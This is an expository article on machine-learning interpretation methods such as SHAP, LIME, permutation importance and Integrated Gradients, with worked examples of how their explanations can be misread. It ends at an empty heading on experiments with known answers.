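# Misuse of model interpretation methods, and guidance on choosing and reporting them

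## What interpretation methods compute and what they are used for

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to data. It takes a set of inputs, called features, and returns a prediction, such as the probability that a borrower will default or the label "dog" for a photograph. An interpretation method produces a human-readable account, called an explanation, of how the model behaves or why it gave a particular output. The explanation may be a ranking of features, a curve, a heatmap over an image, or a statement that a higher income would have secured the loan.

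People need interpretation methods because they cannot read most modern models directly. The statistician Christoph Molnar points out in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook, that a single prediction from a neural network can involve millions of multiplications, far more than anyone could follow. Engineers, bank validators, scientists and regulators therefore work from explanations, which leave out most of the model and do not support every conclusion people draw from them. To recognize unsupported conclusions, readers need some knowledge of what each common method calculates, because words like "importance" and "attribution" suggest much more than the calculations support.

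### Readable models and explained ones

An inherently interpretable model needs no separate explanation because people can read its structure. Examples include a linear regression with a few coefficients, a short decision tree, a list of if-then rules, and a generalized additive model (GAM), which in its basic form adds up one curve per feature. To get an interpretable model, the developer restricts training to models of these forms. With a post hoc method, the developer trains whatever model predicts best and then applies the interpretation technique to it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) bases its argument for interpretable models on faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. It argues that these models provide their own explanations, which are therefore faithful.

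Models can be readable to different degrees. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, separate models that a person can run through in their head from models whose parts only make sense one at a time. A list of a thousand rules belongs in the second group, however clear each rule is. The line between readable models and post hoc methods is also blurry. In a linear regression, multiplying a feature's value by its coefficient and subtracting the average of that product over the data gives a Shapley value, which textbooks usually classify under post hoc methods.

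Many post hoc methods are model-agnostic, meaning they need only the model's inputs and outputs. They sample some data, alter it, run the model on the altered data, and summarise what changed. The same code therefore works on a forest of decision trees and on a neural network. It also runs on a bad model, and Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that the output can look meaningful with no sign that anything is wrong.

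Methods also differ in scope. A global method describes a model's average behaviour over a dataset, and a local method explains one prediction, so neither can replace the other. A feature that affects only three applicants in ten thousand will rank very low globally, even if it alone decides the outcome for those three.

### Describing a whole model

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts after someone scrambles one of its inputs. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which are large collections of decision trees, but it works on any model. The recipe in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, part of the manual of a standard Python library, is short. Score the finished model on a dataset, shuffle one column so that each row receives some other row's value, and score the model again. Repeat the shuffle several times and take the average drop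 in score as the feature's importance. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, write the same idea as a ratio:

$$\text{model reliance} = \frac{\text{expected error with the feature scrambled}}{\text{expected error with the data intact}}$$

A ratio of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means that the error doesn't change. The ratio can also be below 1, for instance when a model treats the outcome as rising with a feature although it actually falls, so that scrambling the feature reduces the error. The calculation needs the true outcomes because it measures how much a feature contributes to the model's accuracy, rather than how it affects the prediction.

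A partial dependence plot deals with the prediction and leaves the outcomes aside. Jerome Friedman proposed it in 2001. For a credit model, the analyst sets the debt ratio of every applicant in the dataset to 10%, keeps the rest of each file unchanged, and averages the predictions. The analyst then does the same at 20%, 30% and so on, and joins up the averages. Formally, with $x_S$ for the feature under study and $X_C$ for all the others, the curve is

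$$f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{X_C}\big[f(x_S, X_C)\big].$$

Friedman's partial dependence plot shows an average, so it can hide differences between cases. If a higher debt ratio raises the predicted risk for half of the applicants and lowers it by the same amount for the other half, the plot is a flat line. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) extends the plot by drawing a separate curve for each case, which makes these opposite changes visible.

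### Explaining one prediction

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) puts a simple stand-in in place of the model in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, build the stand-in for a text by deleting random words many times over and running the model on every mutilated copy. Each copy gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. They then fit a linear model to the results, with the presence or absence of each word as its inputs and a cap on the number of words it may use. The coefficients of that small linear model are the explanation. For images, the pieces are patches of similar pixels, which LIME greys out. In symbols, LIME looks for the stand-in $g$ that minimises

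$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ mimics the model $f$ on nearby cases, $\pi_x$ fixes what counts as nearby, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity.

SHAP gives each feature a share of the gap between one prediction and the average prediction. Explanations that hand out a number per feature in this way are feature attributions. The sharing rule comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Other researchers had already applied the rule to models, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, recount, before Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave SHAP its name and released the software. For a model with $d$ features, which together form the set $N$, the share of feature $i$ is

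$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The value function $v(S)$ represents the model's prediction from the features in $S$ alone. The bracket is the change in that prediction from adding feature $i$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when all the features are added in random order. A Shapley value is thus a feature's average contribution over all possible orders.

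Take a credit model with two features, late payments and debt ratio. Over all applicants it predicts a 10% risk of default on average. For one applicant it predicts 22% from the late payments alone, 14% from the debt ratio alone, and 30% from both. If the late payments come first, they add 12 points and the debt ratio then adds 8. If the debt ratio comes first, it adds 4 and the late payments then add 16. Each order has probability one half, so

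$$\phi_{\text{late}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(22-10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(30-14) = 14, \qquad \phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(14-10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(30-22) = 6.$$

The shares sum to 20 points, the difference between the average of 10% and this applicant's 30%. On their own, the two features account for only 12 + 4 = 16 of those points. The other 4 arise from the combination, and Shapley's rule splits them evenly, 2 to each, without drawing on anything in the applicant's file. The figure of 22% "from the late payments alone" also depends on the choice of value function, because the model cannot run without some debt ratio. Other value functions would give other shares.

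Lundberg and Lee justify the rule with a uniqueness theorem. For a given value function, only the Shapley shares have all three of these properties: they add up to the prediction when added to the average, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Computing the shares exactly requires a value for every subset of features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. One version of the software, KernelSHAP, estimates the shares by a weighted regression on a sample of subsets. Another, TreeSHAP, uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values quickly.

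Gradient heatmaps, or saliency maps, show how sensitive a model's output is to each pixel of an image, much as coefficients do for the inputs of a linear model. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes the derivative of the score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel, which takes one backward pass through the network. The bright pixels are those where the smallest change would move the score most. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps, with a colour-segmentation step, to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object locations. Their network had trained on labels alone, so the maps hold some information about where the object is.

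A derivative describes only the immediate surroundings of an input, however, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a tiny network on which it fails. The output equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the plain gradient gives the input no credit, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, accumulates the slopes along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, which is a reference input such as an all-black image, to the actual input $x$:

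$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output. In general, the contributions sum to the difference between the prediction at the input and the prediction at the baseline. In practice, 20 to 300 evaluations of the network are enough to approximate the integral.

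A counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision, rather than assigning each input a share of the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a loan applicant who was refused with an income of £30,000 but would have been accepted with £45,000. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, but Wachter and colleagues add that several different ones may help more than the single nearest, since the applicant may be unable to change some of the variables. Producing a counterfactual does not require access to the model's internals.

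### What people use explanations for

Much of the everyday use of interpretation methods is for debugging. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) studied how organisations use explanations and found that most deployments served engineers working on the model rather than the people it affected. Engineers look for problems such as leaked data, which is information in the training set that will be missing or meaningless once the model is in use. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the outcome. Held-out test data contain the same leak, so the accuracy looks excellent, but an engineer can spot the problem by seeing "patient ID" in a short list of influential features.

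"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which belong to message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere.

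Explanations are also used in deciding whether to approve a model. This is part of model validation, the checks that an organisation makes, often through a separate team, before and after it puts a model to use. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), a survey that drew on industry use cases from the bank NatWest, lists among the users of explanations the model risk analysts who challenge a model, check its robustness and approve it for deployment. Explanations can change which model is approved. Ribeiro and colleagues compare two text classifiers and show that the one with higher accuracy on validation data is much worse, which a reader can see from the words it relies on.

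Scientists instead use these methods to learn about the world. Molnar and colleagues list studies that used partial dependence plots to understand how people decide before an evacuation, permutation importance to infer behaviour from smartphone use, and SHAP to relate critical illness to health records. These methods describe a model, so their output describes evacuees or patients only if the model approximates the process that generated the data, and researchers have to argue for that separately. Equally accurate models may also rely on quite different features, which makes it unclear which one to interpret.

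Wachter and colleagues set out three things an explanation might do for someone refused by a lender: help the person understand the decision, give grounds to contest it, and show what would have to change for a better result next time. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues reviewed about 400 contributions to the field and found that understanding the model and complying with regulation were the two goals that prevailed across the different audiences for explanations.

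Outsiders can also study a proprietary model, but they have to make assumptions. Fisher and colleagues examined COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, without access to the model. They took a broad class of models that could reproduce the published scores fairly well and calculated the most and the least that any of these models relied on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS. This conclusion holds only if at least one well-performing model in the class relies on those variables to the same degree as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company could check.

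The same explanation can be good enough for one of these purposes and useless for another. A false lead does little harm to an engineer looking for data leakage, because checking the data will quickly expose it. An applicant who has been refused a loan usually has no way to check the lender's explanation.

### Misuse

Misuse of an interpretation method means using an explanation to draw a conclusion that the method, its settings or the data do not support, even if the software ran correctly. In research on automation, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" to mean overreliance on automated systems and "disuse" to mean neglect of systems that would have helped. Misuse of explanations is somewhat broader than overreliance, since an analyst can choose the wrong baseline without trusting the output too much. Shipping the newsgroup classifier because of its 94% accuracy, without looking at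 a single explanation, would be disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, because explanations reveal the fault in minutes.

Misuse comes in three kinds, each with its own remedy. The simplest is choosing the wrong method for the question, and the remedy is to change the method. Molnar and colleagues generated 20 features of pure noise and an unrelated target, then trained a standard tree-based model on a small sample, so the model fitted chance patterns in the data. Global SHAP importance showed that the model used a number of the features, while permutation importance on fresh test data showed that none of them mattered. Both results are correct, because the model uses the features but they don't improve its accuracy on new data. An auditor who runs permutation importance on test data to find out whether a lender's model uses postcodes could therefore wrongly conclude that it doesn't, even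 if it uses them in every prediction. Sometimes a method cannot express the right answer. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent image patches will explain the label.

A second kind of misuse is choosing unsuitable settings or not reporting them. Sarpong and Commey show how much the baseline can change the result, using a model that multiplies two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, at the input $(1, 1)$. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients attributes one half to each feature. With a baseline of $(1, 0)$, it attributes 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second. Neither result is wrong, but a reader who does not know the baseline cannot tell which comparison was made. Every method above has settings like this, and software often sets them by default.

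| Method | Choices that can change the explanation |
|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Training or held-out data; the measure of error; the number of shuffles |
| Partial dependence plot | The dataset to average over; the grid of values to try |
| LIME | What counts as a piece of the input; how fast the weights shrink with distance; the number of samples; the cap on features |
| SHAP | The value function; the reference data; exact or approximate calculation |
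| Gradient heatmap | Which output score to differentiate; how to merge the colour channels |
| Integrated Gradients | The baseline; the number of steps along the path |
| Counterfactual explanation | The measure of distance; which features may change; how many alternatives to show |

The remaining kind of misuse is to draw an unsupported conclusion from a correct output. The method suits some question and its settings are sound and stated, but the conclusion goes beyond what the output shows. Causal conclusions are the usual example, and Molnar and colleagues list them among their pitfalls. In the credit case, the 14 points for late payments describe how the model moves from its average to this applicant's 30%. They are not evidence that late payments cause defaults. A model finds correlations in its training data, as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues stress, and establishing a cause takes prior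 knowledge from outside the model. Better settings will not fix this, so the remedy is to drop the conclusion or find other evidence for it.

Counterfactual explanations, which are phrased with "if" and "would have", are also open to this misreading. Wachter and colleagues state explicitly that such statements require no knowledge of how income and repayment are causally related. If an applicant raises their income to £45,000 and nothing else changes, they will get the loan as long as the lender keeps the same model. The lender would have to study borrowers to learn whether the extra £15,000 makes the applicant any more likely to repay.

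## What the mathematics allows an attribution to show

When SHAP works out what a credit model predicts from late payments alone, the value function is the rule for filling in the missing debt ratio. Analysts mostly choose between two rules. The interventional value function, also called the marginal one, keeps the known features at the applicant's values and draws the others from the whole dataset, whether or not the combination is plausible. The conditional value function draws them only from people who share the known values. For an applicant with many late payments, it averages over the debt ratios of other late payers, who probably owe more than most people. With $S$ for the known features and $\bar S$ for the rest,

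$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

The two rules give the same Shapley values when the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey note, but generally give different values when the features are correlated.

### A feature that the model ignores

Suppose a model returns its first input, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and the second feature always equals the first in the data. Both features average zero. The prediction to explain is $f(1, 1) = 1$.

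| Known features | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ in one row. When only $x_2$ is known, the interventional rule draws $x_1$ from the whole dataset, where it averages zero. The conditional rule uses only cases with $x_2 = 1$, and in all of them $x_1$ is 1 as well. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can arrive gives

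$$\text{interventional: } \phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = 1, \quad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0,$$

$$\text{conditional: } \phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = \tfrac12, \quad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = \tfrac12.$$

Let $x_1$ be income and $x_2$ a postcode index that tracks income exactly. An auditor who wants to know whether the lender's formula uses the postcode needs the interventional values, which correctly give the postcode 0. Someone who wants to know how much they can infer about residents' scores from their postcode needs the conditional values, which give it ½. The auditor would be wrong to conclude from the 0 that the lender scores all postcodes alike, or from the ½ that the formula uses the postcode.

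Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use nearly the same example to argue that the conditional rule is a mistake, since it gives credit to an input that the function ignores. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional rule, but their software computed the interventional one as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that this approximation is the right quantity, and they warn other researchers against "improving" it. They add that the SHAP developers have since changed the version for decision trees accordingly.

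They also ran a numerical test in which they took a feature's true contribution to a linear model to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. On simulated data and smartphone sensor readings, interventional estimates came closer to this standard than conditional ones. But this standard is the interventional Shapley value of a linear model, so the test measures how far the conditional values depart from the interventional ones and cannot show which a user needs.

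Both rules have a drawback. Conditional values cannot distinguish between models that agree on all real cases. In the example above, $f = x_1$, $f = x_2$ and the average of the two all get ½ and ½. Interventional values depend on how the model treats combinations that never occur, such as $(1, -1)$. For the model $f = x_1 + 10(x_1 - x_2)$, the bracket is zero on every real case, so the model returns $x_1$, but its interventional shares at $(1, 1)$ are 11 and −10. These shares correctly describe the formula, including a term that has no effect on any real case.

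Some critics consider it a defect that attributions depend on the reference data. Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi describe a model that adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2. If 90% of cases have $x_1 = 2$ and 50% have $x_2 = 2$, then at the input $(2, 2)$ the first feature gets an attribution of 0.1 and the second 0.5, although the model weights them equally. Janzing and colleagues reply that this is correct, because attributions explain why a prediction differs from the average, and a value that nearly every case has explains little of that difference. Their reply is convincing as long as the analyst states the reference data.

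### A feature that helps without being informative

Let $y$ be the quantity to predict, and let $d$ be a disturbance unrelated to $y$. The first feature measures their sum, $x_1 = y + d$, and the second measures only the disturbance, $x_2 = d$. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ predicts $y$ exactly because the disturbance cancels. If $y$ and $d$ both have mean zero, the interventional Shapley values at $(x_1, x_2) = (3, 1)$ are 3 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, which sum to the correct prediction of 2.

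The second feature gets a substantial share, yet on its own it carries no information about $y$. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees age high on the list of important features may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common among older people.

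Changing the method usually doesn't help. The table shows several methods' results for $x_2$ in this example, assuming $y$ and $d$ are normally distributed with variance 1 and the model's decision changes where its output crosses zero.

| Method | Result for the suppressor $x_2$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 |
| Partial dependence plot | A straight line with slope −1 |
| Interventional SHAP | −1 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.25 |
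| Integrated Gradients, baseline $(0, 0)$ | −1 |
| Permutation importance | Mean squared error rises from 0 to 2 |
| Nearest counterfactual | Change $x_2$ from 1 to 2 (and $x_1$ from 3 to 2) |
| Average prediction among cases with the same $x_2$ | 0 everywhere |
| Covariance of $x_2$ with the prediction | 0 |

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, proved the general pattern for a two-class problem in which the noise in the two features can be correlated to any degree. They derived formulas for each method applied to the best possible classifier. Whenever the noise is correlated, LIME and all the methods in the first seven rows assign the suppressor some importance. The suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature, so keeping only the top-ranked features does not reliably exclude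 it. The methods that gave it exactly zero all use the correlations in the training data as well as the model.

A feature can be important to a model without being informative about the outcome. Haufe and colleagues point out that people infer one from the other in several kinds of work. A scientist does so when searching a list of influential genes for new links to a disease, and so does an expert who rejects a model because it highlights something medically irrelevant. A hiring model that puts weight on sex may be using a link between sex and the outcome, or removing the effect of sex from some other measurement, and the attribution does not distinguish the two.

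Readers can make the same mistake with a model simple enough to read directly. The coefficients of $x_1 - x_2$ are visible, but a reader can still misinterpret the −1 as a fact about the data. A faithful account of the model is therefore not enough to support conclusions about the data, even when the model is its own explanation.

Two narrower conclusions are still correct. The model's output depends on the value of $x_2$, so an engineer can conclude that the program reads it. The model's predictions are also more accurate because of $x_2$, as permutation importance indicates. To find out whether $x_2$ is informative by itself, an analyst can compare it with $y$ in the data, without using the model.

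Some researchers already correct for suppressors. The brain-imaging study *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* replaces each regression weight with the covariance between the feature and the predicted score, as in the last row of the table, and justifies this with a two-connection example much like the one above. This method handles the suppressor correctly, but it is wrong for the auditor in the income and postcode example, because the covariance gives the postcode as much credit as income even though the model does not use the postcode.

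It is hard to say how often suppressors mislead people in practice. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors are widespread and name plausible cases, such as lighting and weather in photographs, but do not count them. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers a linear problem with two features, and that real suppressors will not always be completely unrelated to the target. It is unclear how much importance a feature with a weak link to the target should receive. But one counterexample is enough to show that an attribution alone does not establish an association between a feature and the target.

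### Whether an attribution reveals what the model does nearby

A refused applicant may ask a question only about the model, such as whether a higher income would raise their score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that for many models, a SHAP or Integrated Gradients value cannot guarantee a correct answer.

A small example shows the main idea of the proof. Two lenders use models based only on income, and both models give a 50% chance of approval at £30,000 and 80% at £60,000. For an applicant earning £30,000 and a baseline of £60,000, the attribution to income is 50 − 80 = −30 percentage points under both models. The chance of approval rises steadily with income under the first model, but under the second it falls between £28,000 and £32,000 and then climbs towards 80%. A £1,000 raise would therefore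 increase the applicant's chance with the first lender and reduce it with the second, even though the attributions are the same. The attribution compares the applicant with a distant baseline, so predictions can vary in any way near the applicant's income without affecting it, provided that changes further away offset them.

The theorem concerns a user who must decide between two descriptions of how the output changes as one feature moves within a fixed distance of the case, such as "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first description, in the worst case over all models that fit it. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly switching to the second, again in the worst case. Whatever rule the user applies to the attribution,

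$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin already achieves ½ and ½. The result holds under these conditions:

- The method is complete, so that the shares sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the baseline. It is also linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the share it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both qualify. The proof covers SHAP with the interventional value function, and for the conditional one Bilodeau and colleagues only expect a similar result.
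- The feature is continuous, and some of the baseline data lie outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include ones that follow either description near the case and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size qualify, and linear models do not.
- The user has only the attribution to go on, and wants a guarantee for every model in the set.

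Later summaries tend to drop these conditions. The theorem concerns what a user can infer from one complete and linear attribution, but Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, so that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. The theorem also does not cover every method. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient, which is not complete, perfectly separates flat models from steep ones if the neighbourhood is small enough.

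A worst-case theorem doesn't establish whether the problem arises in ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average over a family of very simple curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random. For baselines in a certain range, the sign of the attribution did not match the sign of the slope in more than a quarter of cases. They then trained small neural networks on five standard tables of data and three image collections, and compared the attributions with what happened when they changed the features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did clearly better than chance on images.

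The theorem is therefore a serious problem for anyone who reads a positive attribution as "increase this" or a zero as "this does not matter". It does not contradict the statement that income accounts for 30 points of the difference from a £60,000 earner. It also does not cover every case to which Bilodeau and colleagues apply it. They criticise a study of cancer trials for taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's estimated result. A criterion is either applied or dropped, but the proof assumes a continuous feature and, by their own account, would extend only to discrete features with more than a few values. The criticism may still be right, but it needs a different argument.

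Other researchers have looked for impossibility results that need weaker assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that linear feature attributions cannot represent even some very simple functions if the data contain a single group of correlated features. It also shows that attributions to groups of features can succeed on these functions.

A user can answer the applicant's question directly by changing the income and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such queries can reach any desired reliability if there is a limit to how fast the model's output can change. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the models that react to ten pixels of a watermark, with no false alarms. That takes little compute for most models, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that a user wants to vary together.

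### An irrelevant feature ranked first

Shapley values for yes-or-no features face an objection from formal logic. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang define a feature as relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. They then look for small models in which Shapley values contradict this definition.

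*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), a later paper from the same group, contains an example that readers can check by hand. The model has two inputs, and all four combinations are equally likely.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is $(1, 1)$. Setting $x_1 = 1$ guarantees a prediction of 1 whatever $x_2$ is, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. The average prediction is 0.75. With only $x_1$ known it is 1, and with only $x_2$ known it is 1.25. The Shapley values are therefore

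$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1.25) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.25 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.25.$$

The feature that settles the prediction, $x_1$, receives zero attribution, and the other feature receives all of it. The attribution to $x_1$ is zero because learning $x_1$ first raises the expected prediction by 0.25 and learning it second lowers it by 0.25, so the two changes cancel. The choice of value function does not cause this result, because the features are independent and both value functions give the same numbers.

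The group has also published classifiers with this fault, but one of them is less persuasive because the calculation averages class numbers as if they were quantities. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, describe a classifier with three yes-or-no features and four classes, numbered 0 to 3. If the first feature is 1, the class is always 1, and otherwise it depends on the other two. For the input $(1, 0, 0)$, the Shapley values are −1/24 for the relevant first feature and −4/24 and −7/24 for the two irrelevant ones. Explaining the probability of class 1 instead gives the first feature ½ and the others 0, which is the correct ranking under the logical definition. The objection still stands, because the two-input model above predicts an actual quantity and Marques-Silva and Huang had already found reversals in classifiers with yes-or-no outputs.

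SHAP can be defended on the grounds that Shapley values divide up the difference from the average prediction. In the example, $x_2 = 1$ does raise the expected prediction for someone who does not yet know $x_1$. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this defence and answer that a feature with no bearing on whether the prediction stays or changes should get no importance. In support, they prove that a smallest set of changes that alters the prediction never includes an irrelevant feature. Their answer is strong if the user wants to know what settled the decision or what would reverse it. If the user wants to know why a prediction is above average, 0.25 for $x_2$ is a defensible answer.

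Létoffé and colleagues propose a different value function, which is 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the two-input example, it gives all the credit to $x_1$. They compared the top five features under this function and under ordinary SHAP on eleven datasets. The average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits. They also found examples of misleading scores in models with continuous inputs and outputs.

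On this basis they call on researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. The examples prove that a SHAP ranking cannot by itself show which features determined a prediction. We don't know how many published rankings are wrong in this way, because low overlap shows only that two definitions differ. The call is therefore justified for papers that say a feature decided an outcome or had no influence on it. It applies less to papers that use SHAP only to describe departures from an average.

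### Attributions and causes

Whether an attribution is a causal effect depends on what someone proposes to change. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the real property of a person or object from the number entered into the program. In the suppressor example, entering 2 instead of 1 for $x_2$ lowers the prediction by 1 without changing $y$. But if the disturbance itself grows by 1, both measurements rise together, and neither the prediction nor $y$ changes.

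Interventional values describe a causal effect in the first of these senses. A program's inputs cause its output, and we can work out the effect of overwriting those inputs without knowing anything about the outside world. Janzing and colleagues make only this causal claim for SHAP, and they stress that it does not cover causal relations between features outside the computer.

To work out how a real change would affect the *prediction*, an analyst also has to know how the features influence one another. For example, an applicant who gets a raise may pay off some debt, which lowers the debt ratio too. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) builds this knowledge into the value function and splits a feature's total effect on the prediction into a direct part and a part that passes through other features. The analyst has to supply the causal relationships, because they cannot be obtained from the model.

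To predict the effect on the *outcome*, such as whether the applicant will actually repay, the assumptions are stronger still. Janzing and colleagues recall the standard formula from causal inference for the effect of setting $X_1$ to $x_1$ when two other features are available:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_1 = x_1)] = \mathbb{E}\big[m(x_1, X_2, X_3)\big].$$

Here $m$ is the true average outcome for given values of the three features, and the expectation on the right draws $X_2$ and $X_3$ from the whole population. The right-hand side has the same form as the interventional value function, with $m$ in place of the model. The two are equal if the model predicts the average outcome correctly for every combination of features, including rare ones, and if the formula applies. It applies only if the other features account for everything that influences both $X_1$ and the outcome, and are not consequences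 of $X_1$. Even then, the formula gives the average effect of setting one feature, whereas a Shapley value averages over steps in which other features are already fixed.

The suppressor model fails these conditions although its predictions are perfect. There $y$ causes $x_1$, so changing $x_1$ does not change $y$, even though $x_1$ has a coefficient of exactly 1. Haufe and colleagues give a medical equivalent, in which treating a symptom may change the model's output without changing the disease. They warn in particular about intensive care, where researchers have used explanations to look for possible treatments. Sarpong and Commey observe that authors rarely state the assumptions behind a causal reading, and that the data satisfy them even less often. This problem affects any paper that recommends a real-world action based on attributions alone.

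### The case for imperfect methods

Christoph Molnar, who has himself published a list of pitfalls, thinks critics can take such results too far. In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, he describes as "explainability perfectionism" the view that nobody should rely on a method until researchers have defined perfectly what it measures. He once got an electric shock from touching a toaster's heating element with a spoon, but still thinks toasters do more good than harm. He argues that, similarly, a scenario in which a method misleads people is no reason to give the method up. He accepts the criticisms as guidance for research, but thinks practitioners should use imperfect methods as long as the net benefit is positive.

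As evidence, he reports that in his experience permutation importance, partial dependence plots and SHAP usually give a coherent picture of the same model, and that partial dependence plots look much like an alternative designed for correlated features. He calls this anecdotal, and says that measuring the net benefit properly would take a representative sample of all applications, which he considers infeasible. He also offers mathematical evidence. For a linear model, SHAP values plotted against a feature fall on a line whose slope is the feature's coefficient, and for a GAM they trace the feature's curve.

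The GAM example is consistent with the impossibility theorem because it uses many SHAP values rather than one. The two lenders' models above are GAMs with a single curve. One attribution of −30 does not distinguish them, but a plot of SHAP values for applicants at every income would show the dip around £30,000. Plotting many cases amounts to querying the model repeatedly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

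Molnar's defence is therefore a good one for people who want to know how a model behaves and look at more than one number. It is weaker for conclusions about the data. In the suppressor example, SHAP recovers the coefficient of −1 exactly, and the three methods he found coherent all give $x_2$ credit. They are correct about the model, but a scientist who took their agreement as confirmation that $x_2$ is related to $y$ would be wrong.

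## Experiments in which the right answer is known

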